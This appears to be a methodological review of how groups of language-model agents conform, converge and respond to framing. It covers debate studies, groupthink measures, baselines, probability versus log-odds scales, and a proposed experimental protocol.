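An agent's individual preference is its choice at the start of the game, before it has any memory. In groups of 24, some preferences grew stronger. For the pair "White" and "African", agents had no individual preference, but their groups favoured "African". For "straight" and "gay", Llama agents individually preferred "straight", but their groups settled on "gay". For "her" and "his", individual preferences were nearly the same across all four models, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

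A group can reverse its members' initial preference because an agent's first choice doesn't determine how it responds to a match or a mismatch. Suppose two agents each pick word A 60% of the time at first and word B otherwise. Once their words match, they keep that word. After any mismatch, each picks B 80% of the time. They will settle on B about 61% of the time.

Group size affected both the strength and the direction of the result. The reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. In a 2025 preprint by Flint, Aiello and colleagues, the share of games in which groups of GPT-4o settled on "African" rose with group size, from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

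A single model's framing gap might therefore not even predict the direction of the group's gap. Majority voting can't reverse a preference, but interaction can if the wording also changes how agents respond to disagreement. A committee of three might also behave differently from one of 24. However, the naming game rewards agents for matching each other and gives them nothing to discuss. When Flint and colleagues let agents add short justifications, neutral agents still produced biased groups, and larger groups were still more biased. Whether reversals also occur with justifications remains untested.

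### What changes an agent's mind in a debate?

Batra and colleagues studied conformity in ordinary multi-agent debate. Their benchmark contains 2,400 questions, with 800 each on knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgment, and safety and refusal. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, have none, so researchers can use them only to measure whether agents change their minds.

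Batra and colleagues had three copies of one model debate each question for three rounds. Their control, which they call reflection, had the same number of rounds but left out the peers' answers. They used Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, all small enough for them to examine the models' internal workings.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of debate minus accuracy of the first vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
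| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Unanimous after 12 rounds of debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Unanimous after 12 rounds of reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

The last two rows come from a longer run on 600 questions and cover only the questions on which the agents initially disagreed. Llama's overall gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero, but its accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions and fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions.

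Debate mainly removed the dissenting votes that could have warned a user about a doubtful answer. When the first majority was wrong, groups of Qwen ended up unanimous on the wrong answer 76% of the time after debate, against 54% after reflection. For Llama, the figures were 76% and 43%. This increase in unanimous errors does not mean that debate made the groups' decisions worse, because agents that converge for any reason will be unanimous more often, whether they are right or wrong.

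Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' chances of being right on the same question, three agents are worth

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. They count as three if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). After twelve rounds, on questions where the agents had first disagreed, the three debaters were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters. After reflection, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

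A low number of effective voters is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning, because agents that shared all their evidence and weighed it perfectly would also be right or wrong together. But such agents should be clearly more accurate than a vote taken before they talked, and these groups improved on that vote by about one point at most.

#### Evidence for and against conformity

To see when agents decided on an answer, Batra and colleagues made them answer after they had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer in a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed it during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Much of the reasoning that agents wrote after reading their peers therefore seems to have justified a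 choice they had already made. The agents could still have had good reason to change their answers, because an agent might recognize a good argument as soon as it reads it.

Batra and colleagues then separated the answers in the peers' messages from the reasoning. For Qwen, a bare answer multiplied the odds of the agent choosing the peer's option over its previous one by about 1.8, while the reasoning without the final answer multiplied them by about 3.7. The larger effect of reasoning counts against simple copying, but reasoning usually reveals which answer it supports, so part of its effect may also be conformity.

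The agents were also more influenced by peers described as reliable. Describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record multiplied the odds of its answer by 1.8 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Calling the peer a tenured professor rather than a member of the public had much less effect, with multipliers of 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2 respectively. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. This is roughly how a sensible person would respond if the descriptions were true.

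The weight that agents gave their own messages is harder to defend. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's message as the agent's own previous response, the odds that the agent chose that message's answer rose by a factor of 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. The arguments were identical, so the label alone caused the increase. Moving the agent's own message before or after the others' changed the odds by about 3% at most. Agents' preference for their own messages works against conformity, and may help explain why the members of Qian's committees so rarely changed their options.

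#### What happens to a lone dissenter

When two agents initially agreed and a third disagreed, debate led to unanimity 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as reflection did. The group settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of these unanimous outcomes, whereas a majority vote on the first answers would have chosen it every time. Discussion therefore gave the lone agent a better chance than a vote would have, but when that agent didn't prevail, it usually adopted the majority's answer.

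If the wording sways two agents and a third resists, the third would therefore sometimes persuade the others. It is unclear whether this happens more often when the third agent is right. For Qwen and Gemma, the original majority won about as often among correct group decisions as among incorrect ones. For Llama, it won in 64% of correct decisions and 80% of incorrect ones, so successful dissent was more common among the correct decisions.

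Groups of Qwen agents converged most on questions where nobody could check the answer. Compared with reflection, debate increased unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 on public policy, but hardly at all on clear moral norms, where the agents already agreed. Framing effects are also hard to dispute on such questions, so if a frame swayed most of the agents at the start, the group could easily end up unanimous.

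The benchmark can't test this directly. Batra and colleagues write several versions of each moral and policy scenario, which they call frames, but these versions change the facts. One multiplies the quantities by ten, and another lets the decision-maker revisit the decision after a year. An agent could reasonably answer such versions differently.

### Is any of this groupthink?

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the concept of groupthink in 1972 to explain how cohesive groups suppress dissent. *Groupthink*, a textbook chapter from Montgomery College, attributes it to a desire for harmony that leads members to avoid conflict and skip critical evaluation. Language models may have no such desire, which raises the question of whether the same pattern can arise without it.

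*GILCID* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures groupthink at the level of the group, using five metrics based on the classic theory and experiments with people. Its framework also covers the related phenomena of conformity pressure, group polarization and the spiral of silence. In group polarization, discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. In a spiral of silence, people who think they are in the minority stop speaking up, which makes the minority look smaller still. Lin and colleagues report that groups of models showed dynamics like those of human groups, with systematic shifts in both their decisions and the positions they expressed. They analyze how task type, group size and authority within the group shape these dynamics, and propose two ways to reduce the harm without retraining the models.

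A shift in decisions is weak evidence of groupthink by itself, since conformity and justified updating can also cause one. An objection that agents have but do not voice would be stronger evidence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests comparing how often agents criticize claims alone and in a group, and checking whether they examine the evidence that others present. In a framing test, an experimenter could ask each agent privately whether the two wordings describe the same outcomes, then check whether any agent says so in the discussion.

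Patterns like a spiral of silence can arise without fear. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) had agents rate films, and separately varied whether they saw earlier ratings and whether they had a persona. Such patterns appeared, and the study attributes them to how models learn to generate language. A model trained on many conversations may simply continue an agreeable one with more agreement.

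Groups can also overlook information even when there is no pressure to agree. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tests, in which each member knows something the others don't. Suppose three agents must choose between two job candidates. All three know the same two facts in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different fact in favour of Ben. Each agent knows two facts for Ann and only one for Ben, but together they know three for Ben. If they discuss only what they all know, they will choose Ann.

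Groups of language models often fail such tests. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found that the groups did not explore the information divided among their members, and that neither larger models nor better individual accuracy reliably predicted success. A mixed-frame group has a similar task if each member has read only one wording. This task should be easier, because any member can work out the other description by subtraction, but the group benefits only if someone mentions it.

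### A group shift is not a framing effect

Discussion can change a group's decisions even if the wording of a problem does not. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, for example, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues had groups of two or three LLMs discuss moral dilemmas for six rounds each and work towards a shared judgment.

In dilemmas involving direct personal harm, being in a group multiplied the odds of a higher acceptability rating for the harmful act by about 1.8. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. In dilemmas with indirect harm, such as flipping a switch, being in a group did not significantly change the ratings. All six models showed the shift, though GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups of three.

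If the agents had only averaged their ratings with their peers', the mean would have stayed the same, so the discussion must have had some other effect. It may have introduced arguments that favoured one side, or the models may have tended to exaggerate their initial lean. But Keshmirian and colleagues gave groups and single models the same dilemmas in the same words, so the shift doesn't measure sensitivity to wording.

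Suppose single models accept a harmful act 40% of the time under one wording and 30% under an equivalent one, and groups accept it 60% and 50% of the time. The groups have shifted by 20 points, but their framing gap is still 10 points. In general,

group's gap − single model's gap = shift under the first wording − shift under the second

A group amplifies or dampens a framing effect only if discussion shifts its answers by different amounts under the two wordings. If individuals accepted an act 40% of the time under one wording and 30% under the other, and groups accepted it 60% and 35% of the time, the shifts would be 20 and 5 points, and the gap between wordings would grow from 10 points to 25. Keshmirian and colleagues measured the shift under one wording. Running the same dilemmas with a second, equivalent wording would measure the other.

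### When following peers helps

The best evidence in favor of discussion comes from *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026). El and colleagues created 9,600 groups, usually of 32 agents, that exchanged messages for eight rounds. Each message stated a position and gave one reason for it. In 6,400 of the groups, the agents chose between two answers to a competition mathematics problem. To give the agents different expertise, El and colleagues showed each one the worked solution to a different problem.

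For all four models tested, groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one more often than the reverse. Accuracy improved most for GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B and Qwen3.5-9B. This is a demanding comparison because the groups started from the majority view of 32 agents that had answered separately. A second attempt does not explain the gain here, though it might in other debates. The agents kept no record of their earlier answers, so without messages from peers they would have faced the same prompt again.

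El and colleagues fitted an equation much like Okawa's to the discussions, and allowed the influence of correct and incorrect agents to differ. Agents with the correct answer had more influence. The groups still conformed, tending towards consensus, but conformity spread correct answers more easily than wrong ones, probably because a correct solution is easier to support with a convincing reason, as it is in human groups.

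Batra and colleagues' groups gained much less, perhaps because their three agents were identical copies with the same information. El and colleagues used ten times as many agents, which had different examples to draw on.

The other 3,200 groups discussed political statements, such as whether mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy. Majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left, the opposite of the drift that Bandaru and colleagues saw among their Republican agents. Such statements cannot be proved or disproved, so the agents could not have been drawn toward a correct answer. El and colleagues did not compare equivalent versions of a statement, so the drift is a group shift rather than a framing effect.

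A direct test would be to reword the mathematics problems and the political statements in the same way, then give the original and reworded versions to the same kinds of groups. If correct answers are influential because their reasons can be checked, discussion should shrink the framing gap on the mathematics problems and have a less predictable effect on the political statements.

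## How the design of a test shapes its result

Two experimenters could test the same group of models and reach opposite conclusions about whether discussion amplifies or dampens the framing effect, even if neither makes an arithmetic mistake. They only have to differ in how they measure the effect, what they compare the group with, or which questions they ask.

### Flip rates and signed gaps

The simplest measure is the flip rate. The experimenter asks each question once in each wording and counts how often the two answers differ. But language models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. If an agent chooses the sure program with probability 0.7 under both wordings, the chance that two runs differ is

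0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

The flip rate is 42%, although there is no framing effect. At a probability of 0.9, the flip rate is still 18%.

This resampling noise can be large. Hao and colleagues sent 198 difficult science questions to a model three times each, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt differed. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 5.37% of 4,116 results changed between two runs. The rate varied widely from model to model, so an experimenter can't assume that a noise level measured on other models applies to their own.

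Repeating identical prompts shows how much of the flip rate is noise. Let p and q be the probabilities of choosing the sure program under the two wordings. Two answers under different wordings differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers under the same wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which averages p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the noise from the flip rate gives

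[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The flip rate exceeds the noise by the square of the framing gap. In the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, the flip rate was 34.3% and the noise was 7.1%, an excess of 27.2 points. If the wording mostly shifted each model between two of the three possible answers, the typical gap was about 52 points (√0.272 ≈ 0.52).

A raw flip rate can fall while the gap between wordings grows. If one copy of a model chooses the sure program with probability 0.80 under one wording and 0.60 under the other, its flip rate is 44% and its gap is 0.20. A majority vote of nine copies chooses it with probability 0.98 and 0.73, which gives a flip rate of 28% and a gap of 0.25. Voting amplifies the effect of wording here, but a reader who looked only at the flip rate would conclude that voting dampens it.

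Consistency scores, such as those in DiscernBench and in Ma and colleagues' tests of judges, have the same weakness. If a single agent strayed from its usual decision 4% of the time and a group did so 8% of the time, the share of scenarios with four matching decisions would fall from 85% for the agent to 72% for the group, about the same drop as in DiscernBench.

The framing gap is signed, so noise averages out over many runs and the sign shows which way the wording shifted the decision. But opposite effects also cancel. If the gap is 0.4 on half the questions and −0.4 on the other half, the average is zero, so the experimenter should also report how much the gap varies between questions.

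Rerunning identical prompts doesn't remove every kind of noise, because models also react to trivial changes of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. In a test of two Llama models on medical triage, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the noise between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. Paraphrases that changed a larger share of the text generally changed more answers, so a fair comparison needs a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text as the framing does.

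Yang and colleagues also show that a signed measure can detect shifts in a model's preference that are usually too small to change its answer. They had Qwen3-32B decide whether biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender raised the flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points compared with a paraphrase, but it moved the model's preference in a consistent direction, away from "professor" when the person became a woman.

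### Probabilities or log-odds

Even with perfect estimates of every probability, two experimenters can disagree about whether a gap grew. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 1. Majority voting can shrink a gap in probability and widen it in log-odds:

| | Probability under each wording | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
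| One copy | 0.80 and 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.56 |
| Majority of nine | 0.98 and 0.99997 | 0.02 | 6.40 |

In the second row, the chance of choosing the gamble falls from about 1 in 51 to 1 in 30,000. This is a drop of only about 2 percentage points, but it reduces the odds by a factor of about 600.

Statisticians say that two factors interact when one changes the effect of the other. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) points out that an effect can be the same in two groups on one scale and different on another. According to *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), an interaction in probabilities can be purely "mechanical", produced by the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 by 23 points but a probability of 0.95 by only 3. A discussion that moved a group towards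 certainty would therefore shrink the gap in probability between wordings even if the wording's effect on the log-odds stayed the same.

This may have happened in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment with information cards. Across all versions of the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash's framing gap fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 points with up to four cards, but the estimated effect of the loss wording in log-odds was −2.1 in both conditions.

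*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction removable if changing the scale makes it disappear. A group's amplification is not removable if the range between its two probabilities contains the single model's range. For example, if the group's probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73 and the single model's are 0.40 and 0.60, the group's gap is larger on every scale that keeps probabilities in order. If neither range contains the other, as in the table, which gap is larger depends on the scale. A reversal in the direction of the effect remains on every scale that keeps probabilities in order.

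Probability is usually the better main scale because it translates directly into numbers of decisions. Over 1,000 decisions, the wording would change the expected number of sure-option choices by 150 for the single copy in the table and by about 20 for the group. Log-odds are more useful for checking whether a gap is smaller only because probabilities near 0 or 1 have little room to differ.

### Answers near 0 or 100%

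A strong preference for one option can hide a framing effect. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the open model gpt-oss-120b chose the sure program almost every time under both wordings of the disease problem, so the gap between them was only 0.02. The wording might have had no effect, or an effect too weak to overcome the model's preference. These possibilities are harder to distinguish with few runs. Even if all 30 runs end in the sure program, the true probability of choosing it could be as low as about 89%.

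An experimenter can leave room for the wording to affect the choice by varying how many people the sure program saves. For each wording, this gives a curve showing how often the agent chooses the sure program at each number. The experimenter can then compare the wordings at the point where the agent chooses it half the time. If that point is 180 lives saved under the lives-saved wording and 230 under the lives-lost wording, switching the wording has the same effect as changing the number saved by 50.

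Another advantage of measuring the framing effect in lives is that majority voting doesn't change it. When each of nine independent voters is equally likely to choose either option, their majority is too, so the vote has the same two halfway points as a single agent. If discussion moves those points closer together or further apart, the voting rule alone can't be the reason.

### What each baseline isolates

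The choice of baseline can also reverse the conclusion. Here are invented results for a group of nine:

| Arrangement | Sure program, lives saved | Sure program, lives lost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent answers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Nine agents vote without communicating | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Nine agents reconsider alone, then vote | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Nine agents discuss, then vote | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

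The discussing group's framing gap is 12 points larger than a single agent's and 15 points smaller than the independent vote's. A designer deciding whether to replace one model with a group needs the comparison with a single agent. To study how agents affect one another, a researcher needs to compare the discussing group with solitary reconsideration, which has the same number of agents, answers and votes but no messages from peers. In this example, reading peers' messages reduced the gap by 10 points.

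Hao and colleagues' accuracy results show how much the baseline matters in real data. On 4,900 questions, one copy of GPT-4o was right 75.1% of the time and a vote of five copies 76.2%. When the copies reconsidered the questions on which they had disagreed and then voted again, accuracy was 77.4%, whether or not they had read one another's reasoning. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would credit discussion with the whole gain, when about half of it came from voting and the rest from answering again.

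The baseline must use the same instruction to reconsider as the debate. When Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o an earlier answer and simply asked it to answer again, it changed 8.8% of its answers, compared with 16.7% when they explicitly asked it to reconsider. A stronger instruction in the debate than in the baseline would therefore make peers look more influential than they are.

Discussion also makes prompts longer, which could affect answers regardless of what the peers wrote. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested this by showing agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. They note that such text can still help, for instance by demonstrating a useful method of calculation. Batra and colleagues used a similar control and found that unrelated reasoning did not reproduce the effect of real peer messages. In a framing experiment, the unrelated text should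 not mention gains or losses, because it may then introduce its own frame.

### Checking that the wordings are equivalent

A framing gap means little if one wording contains a fact that the other lacks. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues used a program to confirm that the probabilities in each pair added up to 100%. Two people then reviewed all 240 scenarios to make sure that both wordings described the same decision, facts and consequences, and that neither added language suggesting one outcome was worse. They revised any scenario that failed and reviewed it again.

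Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak scenario has two versions. One says that 200 of 600 people will be saved for certain, and the other says that 400 will die. Only the second mentions deaths explicitly. After reading cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of runs of the second version, but in at least 96.7% of runs of every other scenario. Excluding the outbreak scenario, their framing gaps were at most 3 points. The experiment can't show whether the models reacted to the framing, the explicit mention of deaths, or a problem they recognized.

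Each topic should also appear in both wordings. Chandramouli and Gernand's original scenarios described an outbreak and a reserve fund as gains, and a storm and a wildfire as losses, so a gap between the gain and loss scenarios could have come from the topics. They fixed this by adding mirrored versions for the models. A test also needs more than one pair of sentences, because the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points across paraphrases of the original scenarios, depending on the model.

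A paper with "framing" in its title may not test equivalent descriptions. *FramingQA* (2026) tests models on questions that suggest either the correct answer or a wrong one. A model that follows a wrong suggestion has made a mistake, but it has not answered two equivalent descriptions differently.

### Familiar problems

Language models have probably read many accounts of the disease problem, including the results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* tested the effect of naming the experiment in the prompt. For gpt-oss-120b, this raised the framing gap from 0.02 to 0.62. In an invented problem with no disease, naming the experiment produced a gap of 0.79. Memory of the published percentages can't easily explain the gap in the invented problem, but the model may have learned that people in framing experiments are supposed to change their minds. There was only one scenario of each kind,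 so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may not generalize.

Conformity also depended on how the task was labelled. The same model never followed a unanimous wrong majority in an ordinary line-matching task, but did so 83.3% of the time when told it was in a replication of Asch's experiment.

Each agent in a group may have its own role description, so such a cue can appear in more prompts. In the labelled disease problem, describing the model as skeptical and independent-minded changed the gap from 0.62 to −0.32. If an experimenter gives that description to one member of a group but not to the single model used as a baseline, the comparison mixes the effects of discussion and of the description.

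### Forced choices and missing answers

A test's result can depend on whether agents are allowed to say they are unsure. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, 98% of the changes in advice between wordings were to or from "uncertain", so counting only reversals between yes and no would have missed almost the whole effect. Forcing a choice could produce yet another result, because unsure models would have to answer yes or no.

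Findings differ on how much this matters. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than 5 percentage points. *GYROval* (2026) reviews conflicting studies of cultural values and attitudes, some suggesting that forced choices weaken measured effects and others that they strengthen them.

The position of a neutral option can also affect the result. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that a model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95.3% of the time in the other two positions. Putting each option in every position equally often cancels this effect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers both "Equal" and "Depends" and reports models' preferences separately from how often they choose these options. A group also needs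 a rule for cases where three agents give three different answers.

Refusals are also answers, and discarding them can distort a comparison. When *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* asked gpt-oss-120b to divide points between two groups of people, the model refused 14.4% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 23.8% when the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt named the experiment and also gave the model an agreeable persona, the rate was 2.5%. If a model refuses more often under a wording that mentions deaths, the answers that remain under each wording may come from different kinds of questions.

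### Who sees the frame

When everyone in a group reads the same wording, that wording can influence the decision through the members' first answers, their messages, and the final decider's own reading of the question. An experimenter can separate these influences by changing who reads which wording. For example, the members could discuss a neutral version once, and a final decider could then read that saved discussion with either the lives-saved or the lives-lost wording. Any difference between the resulting decisions would have to come from the decider's reading of the question. In the reverse test, the members' wording would vary and the decider would always read the neutral version.

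A test could also show the frame to only some members of the group. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) varied the number of agents with a fixed opinion in an otherwise neutral group. The agents' justifications often became very similar even when their numerical opinions moved only moderately, so an experimenter should measure the members' decisions rather than how similar their language becomes. However, agents with fixed opinions influence a group more strongly than a frame does, because an agent that has read a slanted question can still change its mind.

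### The clinical chair study

*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, October 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the final decider. It simulated a hospital department discussing 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. The experiment varied the personality of the department's chair rather than the wording of the cases.

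Seven agents took part. A resident and a radiologist reported each case, and a neurologist, an anesthesiologist and a rehabilitation physician assessed the risks. Bai and colleagues generated these statements once per case and replayed them unchanged in every run. A deputy and the rehabilitation physician then debated the options, and the chair decided whether to operate now, order more tests first, treat without surgery, or postpone.

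The chair had either no persona or one of three. A consultative chair asked colleagues for their views and responded to objections. An autocratic chair decided quickly and dismissed objections. An avoidant chair magnified risks and tried to shift responsibility to the family. The deputy's instructions changed to match the chair's persona, so the results reflect the combined effect of both roles rather than the chair's alone. Each case had three runs with each version of the chair.

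| Chair's persona | Operate now | Surgery planned, now or later | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

The autocratic chair chose immediate surgery more often than the chair without a persona in 13 cases and less often in none. The avoidant chair chose it less often in 17 cases and more often in none. The consultative chair made no clear difference. A test that measured only whether the department planned surgery would have shown almost no effect, because the personas mainly changed the timing of surgery.

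The effects also appeared when Bai and colleagues removed the rules of conduct and described only the chair's character. The autocratic chair then operated immediately in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%. On ten of the cases, the autocratic and avoidant effects kept their direction when a different model played the chair and deputy, and when the rules were reworded.

#### Agreement beyond chance

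At first sight, the autocratic and avoidant chairs look more reliable, because repeated runs of a case agreed much more often. But runs will also agree if a chair gives nearly the same answer to every case. To calculate how often this happens by chance, imagine that each run draws its decision at random, with the chair's overall shares as the probabilities. Three runs then all agree with probability

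p₁³ + p₂³ + p₃³ + …

where each p is the share of one decision. The autocratic chair operated in 93% of runs and ordered tests in 7%, so chance alone would produce full agreement in about 81% of cases. The observed figure was 85%. Without a persona, the chair's decisions were more varied, and chance would produce full agreement in only 25% of cases, half the observed figure.

Fleiss' κ (kappa) makes a similar correction using pairs of runs:

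κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Without a persona, about 65% of pairs agreed, against 49.5% expected by chance, so κ is 0.155 / 0.505, or 0.31. With the autocratic chair, 90% agreed, against 87.6% expected by chance, so κ is about 0.20. For a rule that always answers "no", observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so κ is undefined.

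The data therefore provide no evidence that the personas made the department's judgment of individual cases more reliable. But with only 20 cases, the estimates are too uncertain to show that reliability stayed the same. Without a persona, for example, κ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.58.

One patient shows what the extra agreement could look like. A 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and the evidence pointed to both a compressed spinal cord and excess fluid in the brain. Without a persona, the chair chose surgery in one run, treatment without surgery in another and more tests in the third. With an autocratic persona, it chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the fluid. The real doctors also operated on the neck, but the man's walking kept getting worse, and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

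Bai and colleagues did not judge which decisions were medically right, and the published cases may have been in the models' training data. Still, an experimenter could easily adapt the design to test framing by replaying the same reports and discussion and changing only the wording of the chair's question.

The chair's persona would also affect the size of any gap. Suppose the lives-saved and lives-lost wordings differ by 1 in log-odds for every chair. Around the observed rates of immediate surgery, the gap would be about 24 percentage points for a chair without a persona, 7 for an autocratic chair and 2 for an avoidant one. An experimenter who measured only probabilities might conclude that an autocratic chair makes a group less susceptible to framing, when the gap is smaller because that chair's rate is already closer to 0 or 100%, where the same shift in log-odds changes the probability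 less.

### A protocol for comparing groups and single models

A better test would cross the frame with the group's arrangement, so that every arrangement faces every question in both wordings. One version, for groups of nine, would work like this:

1. Write 60 new questions in both wordings, with four paraphrases of each wording. Have people check that the wordings are equivalent.
2. In a pilot, adjust the options until a single agent chooses each about 20% to 80% of the time. Then fix the questions and the analysis plan, and collect fresh answers for the main test.
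3. For each question and wording, run 20 batches, five with each paraphrase. In every batch, nine agents answer separately, without being told which effect the test measures. Randomize the order of the options.
4. Continue each batch in two ways from the same first answers. In one, the agents reconsider alone. In the other, they read one another's answers. Use the same number of rounds, the same request to reconsider and the same majority vote.
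5. Record refusals and uncertain answers as separate outcomes.

The first answers provide two baselines without extra queries. Their average estimates what a single agent does, and their majority is the independent vote. With one round of reconsideration and one of discussion, the test needs 2,400 batches and 64,800 short answers. Some questions should also have a version with different facts, to detect a group that always gives the same answer.

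A suitable statistical model for the sure program's probability P is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α_g + β_g · F + u_qg + v_qg · F + w_k + r_b

- g is the arrangement: a single answer, an independent vote, solitary reconsideration or discussion.
- F is +½ for the lives-saved wording and −½ for the lives-lost wording, so β_g is the framing effect in log-odds for arrangement g.
- α_g is that arrangement's general preference for the sure program.
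- u_qg and v_qg let the preference and the framing effect vary from one question to another.
- w_k is the effect of the particular paraphrase.
- r_b accounts for the first answers that the arrangements in a batch share.

The experimenter then converts the results back into probabilities and averages them over the questions. The main quantity to report is the difference between two framing gaps:

D = [P(sure | saved, discussion) − P(sure | lost, discussion)] − [P(sure | saved, baseline) − P(sure | lost, baseline)]

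If the baseline gap is positive, a positive D means the gap is larger with discussion than at baseline, and a negative D means it is smaller, unless the gap has reversed. The experimenter should report D against a single answer, to show whether the group amplifies or dampens the effect, and against solitary reconsideration, to show what the peers' messages contributed. The experimenter should also report all the underlying probabilities, so readers can check whether the conclusion depends on the scale.

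The experimenter can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 60 questions at random from the original 60, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each question together. Zhang and colleagues resampled their scenarios this way. If D varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval would extend at most about 8 points on either side of the estimate. Doubling the number of questions would narrow that to 5 points, while doubling the runs per question would narrow it only to 6.

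Calling a result close to zero requires a threshold fixed in advance. Chandramouli and Gernand called a gap small only if its whole 95% interval lay within 10 points of zero. By that standard, only 2 of their 24 combinations of model and card limit had a small gap, and several others were inconclusive. Applying the same rule to D would keep an experimenter from concluding that there is no effect when there is too little data to tell.

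With the invented figures for the group of nine, a complete result might be that the framing gap rose from 20 points for one agent to 32 for the group after discussion, so D was 12 points (95% interval 5 to 19). Compared with solitary reconsideration, D was −10 points (interval −17 to −3). The group was more sensitive to the wording than one agent, but less than if its members had reconsidered alone.
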